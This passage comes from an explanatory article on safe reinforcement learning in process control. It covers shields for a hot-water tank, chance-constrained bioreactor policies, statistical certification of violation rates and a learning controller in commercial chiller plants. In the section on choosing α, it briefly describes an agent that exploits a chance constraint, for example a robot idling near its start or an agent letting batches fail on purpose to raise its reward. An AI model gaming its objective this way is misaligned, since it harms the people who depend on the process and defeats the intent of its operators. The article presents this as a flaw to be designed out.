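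The library generates the model automatically for these grid worlds, but for a plant, an engineer has to write it in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models. The software also has to list every state, which limits it to small problems. Ten measurements with 20 levels each give about 10 trillion states.

### Learning the probabilities during training

Engineers often know what can happen in a plant but not how likely it is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts from a map of the possible transitions and estimates their probabilities while the agent trains. For the tank, this map is the coarse model that the worst-case shield already uses. Learning the probabilities would let the agent use commands that the worst-case shield bans, such as opening the valve at 94 litres.

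The estimates are ranges, which narrow as data come in. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. When an action is blocked, the agent loses the reward and also collects no data about the action, so a robust shield may block a harmless action forever.

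Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps, when it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When they restricted these random picks to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five simulated tasks. Ignoring the shield may be acceptable in a simulator, but on the tank, with one command a second, it would mean an average of three commands a minute that the shield doesn't check.

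The shield is also weakest at the start. It was recomputed every 1,000 episodes, and until the first update almost every action was classed as too risky. The robust shield then mostly used its fallback, which allows any action whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. These early estimates were based on the map and the shield's starting assumptions, with no data.

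After training with the robust shield and a threshold of 5%, the final policies still differed widely in safety:

- In a task with a choice between a safe road and a risky one, none of the episodes were unsafe, compared with 40.1% for an agent without a shield.
- Near a simulated gravity well, the shield reduced unsafe episodes from 99.2% to about 4%.
- In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, which is above the threshold. The shield relied mostly on its fallback there, because the other plane moved at random and its behaviour took more data to learn.

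The results depended heavily on how many steps the shield looked ahead. The roads in the first task were 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road. Near the gravity well, raising the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. An engineer choosing the lookahead for a plant would first have to know how long damage can take to appear.

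### Tasks with a deadline

The rules so far only prohibit things, but plants also have tasks that must be done on time, such as flushing a filter once per shift. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) presents a method that guarantees the agent will complete such a task with at least a chosen probability in every episode, including the first. The agent is free to explore the rest of the time.

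The state has to include the progress of the task and the time left. An agent with hours to go can try things out, while one with minutes to go has to get on with the task. The engineer doesn't need exact probabilities, but must know which transitions are possible and which one each action produces with probability at least 1 − ε. If the agent is d steps from finishing and k steps remain, the probability of finishing in time is at least

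Σ C(k, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to (k − d)/2, rounded down

Here i is the number of steps that go wrong, and C(k, i) is the number of ways to place them among the k steps. Each failure uses up two steps, the one that fails and one to undo the setback, so i goes no higher than half the spare time. The formula assumes that a failure never sets the agent back by more than one step.

Suppose ε is 0.1, the required probability is 0.7 and the agent is four steps from finishing. Before allowing an exploratory action, the algorithm assumes that the action will leave the agent five steps away. If eight steps are left before the action, seven remain afterwards and the bound is 0.85, which is above 0.7, so the agent may explore. If only seven are left before the action, the bound is 0.53, which is below 0.7, so the agent has to head for the goal.

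Aksaray and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had to collect a package, deliver it and return to base within 62 steps, while earning rewards for flying over certain areas. It completed the task in 85.3% of 400,000 episodes, above the required 70%. An agent that learned the task from rewards alone completed it in 35.8%. The guarantee covers only the total time, so the drone could be late for the pick-up if it made up the time later.

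An engineer who is unsure of ε can choose a larger value, but this can reduce the agent's reward. In a separate set of runs, raising ε from its true value of 0.1 to 0.2 increased the drone's task completion rate from 83.9% to 99.0%. Its average reward fell from 194 to 131, because it spent less time exploring. Even a 1% failure rate would mean 4,000 failures in 400,000 episodes. That is acceptable for a task that an operator can finish by hand when the agent runs late, but not for one where a missed deadline causes an accident.

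### Rules about commands alone

The valve's three-second rule depends only on commands, so enforcing it requires no knowledge of the flows. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, studies rules of this kind using supervisory control theory, which covers systems that change through separate events, such as a valve opening or a machine starting. A supervisor tracks the events so far and disables any next event that would break the rule. Chen's example is a wheeled robot whose faulty motor drive is more likely to fail after two right turns in a row. The supervisor needs only an automaton for the rule. Chen proves that a supervisor can be built for any rule a finite automaton can express, provided that no permitted sequence begins with a forbidden one.

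Chen also asks whether such a rule prevents the agent from learning the best policy. Many algorithms need to try every action in every state. In a 4 × 4 grid, a ban on two consecutive moves to the right still permits this. An agent that has just moved right into a cell can't move right again, but it can enter the same cell from below and then move right. A rule that permits a move to the right only directly after a move down prevents the agent from ever trying that move in the top row, because no move down leads there. Checking in advance whether a rule lets the agent try every action in every state requires a known, deterministic environment, although enforcing the rule does not.

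This result has limited use for a rule that protects equipment permanently. Chen's agent learns the policy that would be best without the rule, so that policy may break the rule as soon as someone removes the supervisor. To find the best policy under a wear rule, the agent has to learn with the valve's history in its state, as in the tank example.

**A supervisor without a plant model can also leave the agent with no permitted action.** Suppose it has the valve rule and the level limits but can't predict the level, and it lets the agent close the valve at 3 litres. Two seconds later the tank may be down to 1 litre. Opening the valve would break the three-second rule, and keeping it closed could empty the tank. Chen calls a state with no permitted action a deadlock and ends the episode there. A real valve has to be open or closed, so one of the rules has to be broken. The tank's shield prevents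 this by blocking the close command at 3 litres.

Supervisory control theory also separates controllable events, which a supervisor can disable, from uncontrollable ones. In the tank, opening the valve is controllable, while a user drawing hot water is not. Chen assumes that every event is controllable and leaves uncontrollable events for later work. The game against the worst case already covers them, because the opponent chooses the uncontrollable events.

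### Rules with unknown numbers

All these methods start from a complete rule, but engineers sometimes know only the form of a rule, such as "never go faster than some speed", and not the number in it. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, learn the number from an expert's judgements while training the agent. They write rules in signal temporal logic, which is similar to LTL but designed for continuous measurements, and which also gives a score for how far a run is from breaking the rule.

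The method needs a template with blanks for the numbers, ten runs that an expert has labelled safe and ten labelled unsafe. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Software searches for the numbers that best separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones.
2. An agent trains with the resulting rule as its constraint.
3. The expert labels 50 new runs by the trained agent, and these join the data for the next round.

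The cycle ends when the expert labels enough of the new runs safe, 90% in two of the tests and 75% in the third.

Yifru and Baheri tested it on three simulated tasks, which took between 6 and 17 rounds. In one, a robot moved in a circle between two boundaries. In another, the robot drove to a series of goals among eight hazards whose 16 coordinates were unknown. In the third, a two-legged running model had an unknown speed limit. A program labelled the runs instead of a human expert. It used the true rule, so its labels were always correct, whereas an expert would make some mistakes.

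The table gives the average number of violations per episode at the end of training:

| Task | No constraint | True rule known | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 390.3 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Hazards | 48.8 | 4.9 | 24.3 |
| Running | 957.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The last column appears to count violations of the learned rule, so it may miss some violations of the true one. For example, the learned speed limit was 3.35 and the true limit was 3.21, so an agent running at 3.3 would break the true rule without registering a violation.

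The learned speed limit still classified every labelled run correctly, which is possible only if no run in that data had a top speed between 3.21 and 3.35. A perfect score on past runs therefore doesn't show that the limit is right. An engineer could err on the side of caution by setting the limit at the highest speed in any run labelled safe. In the circle task, the learned boundary was too strict on one side (−0.93 instead of −1.20) and too lenient on the other (1.06 instead of 1.00).

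Yifru and Baheri state that their method doesn't guarantee a safe policy. Until the rule is accurate, nothing stops the agent from entering unsafe states, and the method needs some of them as unsafe examples. Training also uses the adjustable penalty from the first section, so the agent learns to follow a rule only after breaking it, even when the rule's numbers are right. Each round used at least a million training steps. At one step a minute, the six rounds of the running task would take more than 11 years in a plant, so the training has to happen in a simulator. A plant could supply the first 20 runs from its records if those records include ten unsafe runs.

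The method could not have found the tank's three-second rule, because it learns thresholds for measurements but not lengths of time. Labels would also be hard to obtain. Valve wear becomes visible only after many thousands of switches, so an expert looking at a single run would have no reason to call it unsafe.

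## A batch bioreactor: limiting the probability of breaking a constraint

The hot-water tank's flows stay between known bounds, so its shield can rule out every overflow. The growth speed of living cells has no such bounds. Two batches of the same culture grow at different speeds, and if almost any speed is possible, no action is certain to keep a batch within its constraints. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) therefore limits the probability that a batch breaks a constraint.

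The simulated reactor grows *Arthrospira platensis*, a cyanobacterium that produces phycocyanin, a pigment used in food and cosmetics. The state consists of the concentrations of biomass, nitrate (the nutrient) and phycocyanin. A batch has 12 intervals, and the agent sets the light intensity and nitrate inflow in each. The reward is the phycocyanin concentration at the end of the batch, minus a small penalty for changing the controls.

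Light and inflow have fixed ranges. These are action constraints, and the agent's neural network cannot output a value outside them. Two state constraints also apply in every interval:

- Nitrate stays at or below 800 mg per litre.
- Phycocyanin stays at or below 0.011 times the biomass.

An agent rewarded for maximising phycocyanin ends up close to the phycocyanin limit, where ordinary variation between batches is enough to break it. Petsagkourakis and colleagues do not explain where the values of the two limits come from. Breaking either limit would probably spoil a batch rather than injure anyone.

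### One probability for every limit and every interval

The requirement is a joint chance constraint:

P(both limits hold in every interval of the batch) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the largest acceptable probability that a batch has any violation at all.

Engineers could instead set a separate bound on the probability of breaking each limit in each interval. With two limits and 12 intervals, a batch has 24 opportunities for a violation. As with the vessel in the first section, a 1% bound on each only loosely limits the probability for the whole batch. Up to 21% of batches break a limit if the violations are independent, but at most 1% do if the violations always occur together.

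Boole's inequality safely converts one kind of bound into the other. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so allowing each of the 24 possible violations a probability of about 0.04% keeps the probability of any violation at or below 1%. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) describes this as the traditional approach and notes that it can be too cautious. In the bioreactor, nitrate that is too high in one interval is likely to be too high in the next, so the sum counts much of the same risk twice.

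Separate bounds are still useful when some violations are worse than others, because a joint bound of 1% would allow all of the violations to be of the worse kind.

Many learning algorithms limit only an average, so the vessel's agent could stay within the limit even if one batch overheated for a very long time. For example, an average excess of 0.1 °C could mean 0.1 °C in every batch, 10 °C in one batch of 100, or 100 °C in one of 1,000. The first pattern violates a joint chance constraint with α = 1%, but the other two satisfy it, so engineers still need a second limit for large excesses.

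### Moving the limits inwards

The agent learns to satisfy the joint constraint by aiming for stricter limits than the real ones. The difference is a margin, which process engineers call a backoff. Petsagkourakis and colleagues set the margins in four steps:

1. They train the agent in simulation with the real limits and a reward penalty for breaking them.
2. They simulate many batches with the trained policy. For each limit and interval, they take a high percentile of the readings and subtract the average. The result is the initial margin.
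3. They tighten each limit by its margin and train the agent again, with the penalty now starting at the tightened limit.
4. They simulate new batches, count how many break the real limits, and scale the margins up or down. They then repeat the training and the count until the violation rate is close to the target.

Suppose nitrate in the eighth interval averages 790 mg per litre and 99% of simulated batches are below 830. The margin is the difference, 40, so the penalty starts at 760, which is 40 below the real limit of 800. If the average falls to 760 and the spread stays the same, 99% of batches will be below 800.

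The initial margins are only a starting point, for three reasons. The retrained policy may have a different spread. A 99% chance of meeting the constraint in each interval does not guarantee a 99% chance over the whole batch. The penalty also applies to every simulated batch above 760, which may push the average lower than necessary.

The scaling in step 4 corrects for all three. It uses one factor per limit, and a Gaussian process predicts which factors to try next from those already tried. Each trial requires retraining the agent, but retraining starts from the previous policy, and the search never took more than 13 rounds. The scaling can also compensate for a badly chosen penalty weight. If a weak penalty lets the agent cross the tightened limits, the count in step 4 goes up and the next margins are wider.

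The light and inflow ranges need no margin, because the agent sets these values itself. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) does the same with a controller that plans ahead using a model. Its margins must cover differences between the model and the plant, outside disturbances, and errors in estimating the state.

### How many clean runs prove a rate

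A count of simulated batches gives only an estimate of the violation rate, since a policy that breaks a limit in 2% of batches may get through 50 batches without a violation. Petsagkourakis and colleagues therefore use a confidence bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the highest violation rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count. To find it at 95% confidence, one raises the assumed rate p until the chance of seeing so few violations drops to 5%. If there were no violations in S independent batches, the calculation is short:

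(1 − p)^S = 0.05

For p = 0.01, S must be at least 299. This minimum rises to 473 if one batch has a violation and to 628 if two do. Tokmak and colleagues used the same calculation with 99% confidence to get 459 noise samples.

A policy has a good chance of passing only if its true violation rate is much lower than the limit being tested. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 299 batches without a violation. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

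The general formula uses a percentile of the beta distribution, but the printed version appears to take the percentile from the wrong tail. After 299 batches without a violation, the printed formula would put the violation rate below 0.02% instead of below 1%. The published results match the correct formula, but an engineer who copies the printed one could certify an unsafe controller.

Choosing among policies also weakens the bound. The search tries five sets of factors at the start and up to 13 more afterwards. If each policy has a 1% chance of passing when it should fail, the chance that at least one of 18 does so could be as high as 18%. Testing the chosen policy on fresh simulated batches would solve this problem with little extra computation.

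### Violation rates and lost product

Petsagkourakis and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, the agent trained on the reactor's equations, with random variation in the starting concentrations and in three growth parameters. In the second, it trained on a Gaussian process fitted to data from eight simulated batches. Each violation rate comes from 1,000 simulated batches.

| | Known equations | Model fitted to 8 batches |
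|---|---|---|
| Target for violations | at most 1% | at most 5% |
| Batches with a violation, no margins | 49% | 76% |
| Batches with a violation, with margins | 0% | 3% |
| Final phycocyanin, no margins | 0.167 | 0.171 |
| Final phycocyanin, with margins | 0.163 | 0.153 |

The margins reduced the final amount of phycocyanin by 2.4% in the first test and by 10.5% in the second. The agents without margins produced some of their extra phycocyanin by breaking the limits, so these figures overstate the loss due to the margins. The reduction was probably larger in the second test because the margins also had to cover the uncertainty of a model based on so little data.

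At 99% confidence, the violation rate is below about 0.5% in the first test and below about 4.5% in the second, so both meet their targets. However, it is unclear whether the 1,000 batches in the second test came from the fitted model or from the original equations. If they came from the fitted model, the 3% does not account for the model's errors.

### Small risks over many batches

The risk also adds up over batches, as it did over repeated openings of the tank's valve. If the risk is 1% per batch, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent batches is 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a risk of about 0.01% per batch. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is that low takes about 30,000 batches without a violation, because the number needed is roughly three divided by the risk per batch.

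Batches are often not independent. For example, if a nitrate sensor drifts, several batches in a row may break the limit. The average violation rate can stay the same while the violations cluster in one month. Dependence also makes the 299-run rule invalid, since 299 batches with the same sensor fault provide much less evidence than 299 independent ones.

### Why the guarantee is about the simulator

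The settings of Petsagkourakis and colleagues allow up to 200 training updates with 1,000 simulated batches each. That is 200,000 batches for a single policy, more than any plant could supply. The policy from step 1 also breaks a limit in about half of its batches. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, a follow-up study by Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), models a reactor whose batches last six days. At that rate, running the 299 batches of the final check one after another would take almost five years.

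The proven violation rate applies only to batches that vary in the same way as the simulated ones. In the first test, each of the three uncertain growth parameters had a standard deviation of 10%. If the real parameters vary by 20%, or a contaminated culture behaves in a way the equations don't describe, the violation rate could be far above 1%. Simulating more batches would reduce the statistical error but not the error caused by differences between the simulator and the real process.

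Mowbray and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of model errors. Their reactor grows microalgae that produce lutein, and its limits are a maximum for biomass, a minimum for nitrate and a maximum ratio of lutein to biomass. They fitted a Gaussian process to 32 simulated batches and penalised the agent for entering states where the model was uncertain. They allowed a 0.1% probability of a violation per batch and divided it equally among the three limits.

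They calculated the initial margins with an inequality that holds for any distribution with a known variance. At a risk of 0.033% per limit, the margin is about 55 standard deviations, whereas 3.4 would be enough for a normal distribution. Such a wide margin would make most processes impossible to run, so they scaled the margins down with the same kind of search as before.

They then tested the policy on the equations that had generated the data, which stood in for the real process. This is a harder test than reusing the fitted model, although both are simulations.

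| Controller | Batches without a violation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mowbray and colleagues | 100% | 15.2 |
| Fixed plan that ignores uncertainty | 5–7% | 16.6–16.7 |
| Replanning at each step, ignoring uncertainty | 15% | 11.6 |

The policy scored about 8% less than the fixed plan but broke no limits in 500 batches. Mowbray and colleagues point out that the two other controllers are not the strongest available, because newer planning methods also account for uncertainty. The 500 batches without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it is below the intended 0.1% would take 2,995 batches without a violation.

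An agent that learns from a plant's own batches needs its widest safety margins at the start, when its model is least accurate. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) presents a controller that improves its model after every simulated batch. With a 95% chance constraint, the average violation was 10 to 100 times smaller than without one. The first batches yielded much less product, but output rose steadily as the controller collected data, so a plant using this method would lose output to safety mostly in its early batches.

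### Plants that never stop

Many plants run continuously, with no final batch after which to count violations. An equal split of α over an unlimited number of steps would leave nothing for each step. Cordiano and colleagues avoid the split by adding a memory to the state, which records whether a violation has already happened. The probability of ever breaking a limit is then a simple sum:

P(any violation) = Σ P(the first violation happens at step t)

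This is exact, because a run can have only one first violation. Counting every violating step, as in the substitute described in the first section, would count a ten-minute overheating ten times. But with the exact count, violations after the first add nothing to the sum, so the agent has no incentive to end an overheating quickly. Engineers would have to add that incentive to the reward or hand control to a backup controller.

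The sum also shows that a permanent guarantee is possible only if the chance of a first violation shrinks towards zero over time. A constant risk of one in a million per minute gives a 41% chance of a violation within a year and makes one certain in the long run. Constant Gaussian noise, which would leave the gas turbine with no safe states, therefore also rules out a permanent guarantee.

In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), the plant can break a constraint only before it reaches a robust invariant set, which is a set of states it never leaves once it enters. A finite number of recorded disturbances is enough to bound that risk with a stated confidence. The guarantee depends on such a set existing.

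### Invariant sets learned from data

A probabilistic controlled invariant set has a weaker requirement. From every state in the set, some policy must keep the plant inside the set for the next N steps with probability at least 1 − α. This requirement is a probabilistic version of the recovery test for the gas turbine. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) computes such sets from recorded transitions, whereas the probabilistic shields for the tank need a written model.

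Their software starts with the set of all states within the limits. For each state, it cautiously estimates the best achievable chance of staying in the set for N steps, and removes the state if the estimate is below 1 − α. It repeats this until the set stops changing, as in the cruise-control calculation of Li and colleagues. During operation, a shield permits only actions that passed the same calculation.

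Random errors in the data may have influenced which states remained in the finished set, so Hashimoto and colleagues treat it as a candidate and check it against a second, independent dataset before they use it. If it fails, they keep using the old set. Each new candidate needs fresh data for its check, for the same reason that the bioreactor policy needs a final test on new batches.

The guarantee covers N steps at a time. If the plant is still in the set afterwards, the next N steps carry the same risk, so the total risk adds up as it does over batches. The method also needs a small safe set to start from, a limited list of actions, and known functions whose weighted sum describes the transition probabilities. Those functions may be hard to justify for a reactor.

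Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a standard toy problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They trained two kinds of agent 30 times each. For each kind, the shield raised the number of runs without violations from 9 to 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one kind and fell from 23 to 20 for the other. With 30 violation-free runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

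### Who should choose α

Petsagkourakis and colleagues let the user choose α. They use 1% and 5%, and Mowbray and colleagues use 0.1%, but none of these values is based on an estimate of how serious a violation would be.

Whoever chooses α should expect the agent to break the constraint as often as α allows. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely in at least 60% of runs while using little energy. The standard method often left the robot near its starting point, where a failed run used almost no energy, and otherwise sent it along a long, cautious route. A bioreactor agent might similarly let one batch in 100 break the constraint on purpose if that raised the average reward.

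Schmid and colleagues changed the objective so that only the cost of successful runs counts. The robot then failed only when it took risks on the way to the target, and in four test environments its successful runs cost 1% to 24% less. They consider the standard method reasonable when a violation is reversible, such as an office at 26 °C instead of 23 °C, but argue that it makes no sense when a violation is catastrophic, because the fuel an airline saves on a flight that crashes is irrelevant.

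When a limit protects only the product, choosing α is a business decision. In the first phycocyanin test, the margins reduced the product by 2.4% and prevented violations in 49% of batches. They are financially worthwhile if a violation loses more than about 5% of a batch's value. In the second test, that threshold is about 14%. Control engineers can calculate the trade-off for several values of α, but the people responsible for the plant's quality and costs should choose it, since they know what a spoiled batch is worth.

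A limit that protects people needs its own α, set by the people responsible for process safety rather than the team that gains from a higher yield. They can derive it from an acceptable frequency of accidents. If a company accepts one dangerous release in 10,000 years from a reactor that runs 60 batches a year, α is 1 in 600,000, and proving that the agent meets this limit takes about 1.8 million clean runs. A simulator could produce that many, but nobody could show that it represents such rare events correctly. For such a limit, the plant needs protection that does not depend on the agent's model, such as an interlock with its own failure-rate class.

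## Two commercial chiller plants: writing down 83 constraints

The bioreactor had two state constraints, and Petsagkourakis and colleagues could write both as formulas before training began. A cooling plant in a real building has dozens of limits, many of which only its operators know, from experience. A team from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building control systems, had to turn that knowledge into inequalities before a learning agent could run two commercial plants. Google was already using similar software to control the cooling of its own data centres.

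### Google's data centres

Google's first system, from 2016, only recommended actions, and operators found that carrying them out took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which acts directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. It drops actions whose effects it can't predict with confidence, and checks the best action against limits that the operators defined. The data centre's local control system then checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

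Google also confined the software to a narrow range of operation, giving up some savings for safety. Cooling efficiency gains still rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. The second check can catch faults in the cloud software or the connection. It helps less with gaps in the rules, because a danger that nobody thought of is probably missing from both lists.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) doubts that the earlier data-centre system was reinforcement learning, and will not count it unless a public first-hand source rules out ordinary predictive control. Rawat does count the later system in the two commercial plants. But in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe the later system's core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, so the two systems probably belong in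 the same category.

### Twelve settings and two kinds of limit

A chiller plant supplies a building with cold water. The water absorbs heat from the indoor air, chillers cool the water again, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Until the trials, a rule-based controller ran both plants. It selected which machines to switch on and set their setpoints.

The agent took over these decisions. At one of the sites, it chose 12 values every five minutes:

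- temperature setpoints for three chillers, for the cooling towers and for free cooling, a mode that uses cold weather in place of the chillers' compressors
- a pump flow and a water pressure difference
- the numbers of chillers, free-cooling chillers, towers and two kinds of pump to run.

Local controllers still did the work of reaching the setpoints. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

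Luo and colleagues wrote 59 action constraints, such as a maximum setpoint for a chiller, and the agent had to satisfy them at every step. They also wrote 24 state constraints, such as keeping a water temperature at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C) for the next few minutes. Whether the plant satisfies these depends partly on the weather and the number of people in the building.

The plants could tolerate small violations of the state constraints, but the team found it very hard to get anyone to quantify how bad a violation would be. Without that number, the team could not weigh violations against energy use in the reward, so they designed the agent to satisfy every state constraint as long as its predictions are correct.

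### From 100,000 candidates to one action

The agent first lists actions that satisfy the action constraints. Even with four values for each of the seven continuous settings, the 12 settings have about 7 million combinations. The software adds one setting at a time and drops values that break a rule before adding the next. This leaves about 100,000 candidates, most of them close to the current settings.

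Ten neural networks then predict what each candidate would do over the next 15 minutes. They learn from the same data but start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree about situations that are rare in the data. For each state constraint, they predict the highest reading in that period, or the lowest if the limit is a minimum. If μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation and u an upper limit, the agent keeps a candidate only if

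μ + ασ ≤ u

The team set α to 1. Under a limit of 45 °F, a prediction of 44.2 ± 0.5 passes because the sum is 44.7. A prediction of 44.6 ± 0.6 fails because the sum is 45.2, even though 44.6 is below the limit. Rejecting actions this way is a form of masking, whereas the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one.

In 95% of steps, the agent exploits: it adds σ to each remaining candidate's predicted energy use and picks the lowest total. In the other 5%, it explores by subtracting σ and picking at random, with better scores more likely to be chosen. Suppose one action is predicted to use 400 ± 10 kW and another 390 ± 30 kW. When exploiting, the agent compares 410 with 420 and picks the first action. When exploring, it compares 390 with 360 and favours the second, whose effect is less certain.

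The agent takes 288 steps a day and explores on about 14 of them. These exploratory actions pass through the same filter as all the others, unlike the random actions in Brorholt and colleagues' work, which ignored the shield.

The margin of one standard deviation is thin. If σ were the true standard deviation of a normally distributed error, an action right at the edge of the filter would have a 16% chance of breaking the limit, and saving energy favors actions near that edge because warmer water takes less energy to produce. But σ measures only how much the networks disagree, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

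The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly ever changed in its logs. As a result, early versions of the networks learned to predict from the state alone. Their average error was low, but a filter can't work with such a network. Every candidate action gets the same predicted temperature, so all of them pass or fail together.

Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted effect matched what cooling experts and past data led them to expect. They turned a few dozen of these relationships into tests and used the combined score as their main criterion for deploying a new network. To fix the fault, they gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from the agent's own control of the plant, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data. The agent's ability to predict violations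 therefore depended on exploration in the real building.

### Three months in two buildings

One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent and the old controller alternated days so that both worked in similar weather. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Each trial lasted three months, and the networks retrained every day.

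The agent used about 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved most in cool weather and under light loads, when the machines had capacity to spare. The team had tuned the old controllers before the trials, so the agent might save more in an average plant. However, Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at other sites.

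The agent satisfied the state constraints most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This is good evidence that the whole system was about as safe as the old controller in those months. The effect of each safeguard is harder to judge, because each plant could run only one version at a time and conditions kept changing. If the team had switched off the uncertainty margin for a few weeks, for example, they couldn't have attributed any difference in the results to that change.

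### Rules that managers know but can't list

Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule. Listing every rule in advance, in mathematical form, was much harder, and they had never needed to do it. The old controller's rules state what to do in each condition, so nobody had to prohibit actions it would never have taken. An agent that searches 100,000 combinations every five minutes may find a harmful one that no engineer has considered.

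Some of the limits also had a complicated form. In one of them, the highest permitted temperature depends on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the managers. Luo and colleagues do not identify them, but the formula looks like a reset schedule, which lets the water get warmer in mild weather. With invented numbers, it might work like this:

- A base temperature falls steadily from 50 °F when it is 60 °F outside to 44 °F when it is 80 °F outside, and stays constant beyond both ends.
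- The limit is 3 °F above the base temperature, but never more than 52 °F.

The limit is then 52 °F on a 60 °F day, 50 °F on a 70 °F day and 47 °F on an 80 °F day. If someone swapped the 50 and the 44 when entering them, the formula's minimums and maximums would combine to give a base temperature of 50 °F in all weather. The limit would stay at 52 °F, which is 5 °F too high on an 80 °F day. The software would report no error, and the agent would use the higher limit to save energy.

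### When no action is left

At some steps, the agent produced no action because no candidates were left after filtering. The team traced the problem to conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to correct them.

Such conflicts can arise between rules that are sensible on their own. Suppose one rule caps a chiller's setpoint at 45 °F and another limits changes to 1 °F per step. If an operator has set the chiller to 47 °F by hand before the agent takes over, the second rule permits only 46 to 48 °F and the first permits nothing above 45 °F.

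State constraints can also leave no actions on the list. The networks predict the highest reading over a period that begins now. If the water is already at 45.5 °F and the limit is 45 °F, no action can bring that maximum under the limit, so every candidate would fail if the predictions were accurate. The probabilistic shields for the hot-water tank handle this case by allowing the least risky action.

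In the chiller plants, the old controller took over again if the list was empty or if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. Either the team or Trane could also switch the agent off by hand. After a manual switch-off, Trane had to flip a switch before the agent could resume.

The old controller thus acted as the backup. Nobody had proved that it would satisfy the 83 constraints, and it sometimes violated them. It was a reasonable backup because it had run the plants before and an empty list often meant that the rules were wrong and the plant was fine.

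The hot-water tank's shield rules out such dead ends in advance, but the chiller plants had no model from which software could compute a similar shield. Engineers could still catch some conflicts beforehand by generating the candidate actions for states in a plant's old logs and checking for states that have none.

### Rules that the old controller broke

The team regularly compared the agent's decisions with the old controller's. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that the agent would have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. The team then worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

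Some state constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them. The similar violation rates in the trial may therefore reflect unrealistic limits as well as how safely each controller operated.

Relaxing a rule because the old controller broke it is risky, since the old controller may have done so only under certain conditions. Suppose it ran a pump below the agent's minimum flow, but only on cool days. If engineers lower the agent's minimum for all days, the agent may use the lower flow on hot days too. Lowering the minimum only on cool days would be safer, but would require another complicated formula.

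Both of the team's methods reveal rules that are too strict, because such rules either leave the agent with no allowed action or increase energy use. Neither method reveals a missing rule, because omitting a limit doesn't take away any of the agent's actions and may even let it save more energy. Someone has to find the omission by noticing that the plant is doing something it shouldn't.

One way to find missing rules is to have people carry out the agent's recommendations before it acts alone. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024), a company's account of its own product, describes a month-long trial of this at a chiller plant on a pharmaceutical site. Staff reviewed each recommended setpoint and gave feedback on the changes they didn't make, and the company used that feedback to improve the agent. This approach relies on the managers recognising a bad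 situation when they see one, so it can't cover rare conditions that don't occur during the month.

Phaidra's agents later ran the site's four plants autonomously an average of 84% of the time. The savings were at first smaller than in the manual trial. Phaidra attributes this to the plants being connected while the four separate agents controlling them did not coordinate.

### The two-hour rule

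To limit wear, one constraint prohibited chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, the agent had to predict whether the others could cool the building for the next two hours. Its other actions required planning only 5 to 15 minutes ahead.

Suppose two chillers can each supply 500 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW), and at 8:00 the building needs 300. One chiller is enough for the next 15 minutes and uses less energy than two, so the agent switches the other off. By 9:00 the building needs 600 tons, but a switching rule forbids restarting the idle chiller before 10:00. Until then, the agent must either break the rule or let the building get too warm.

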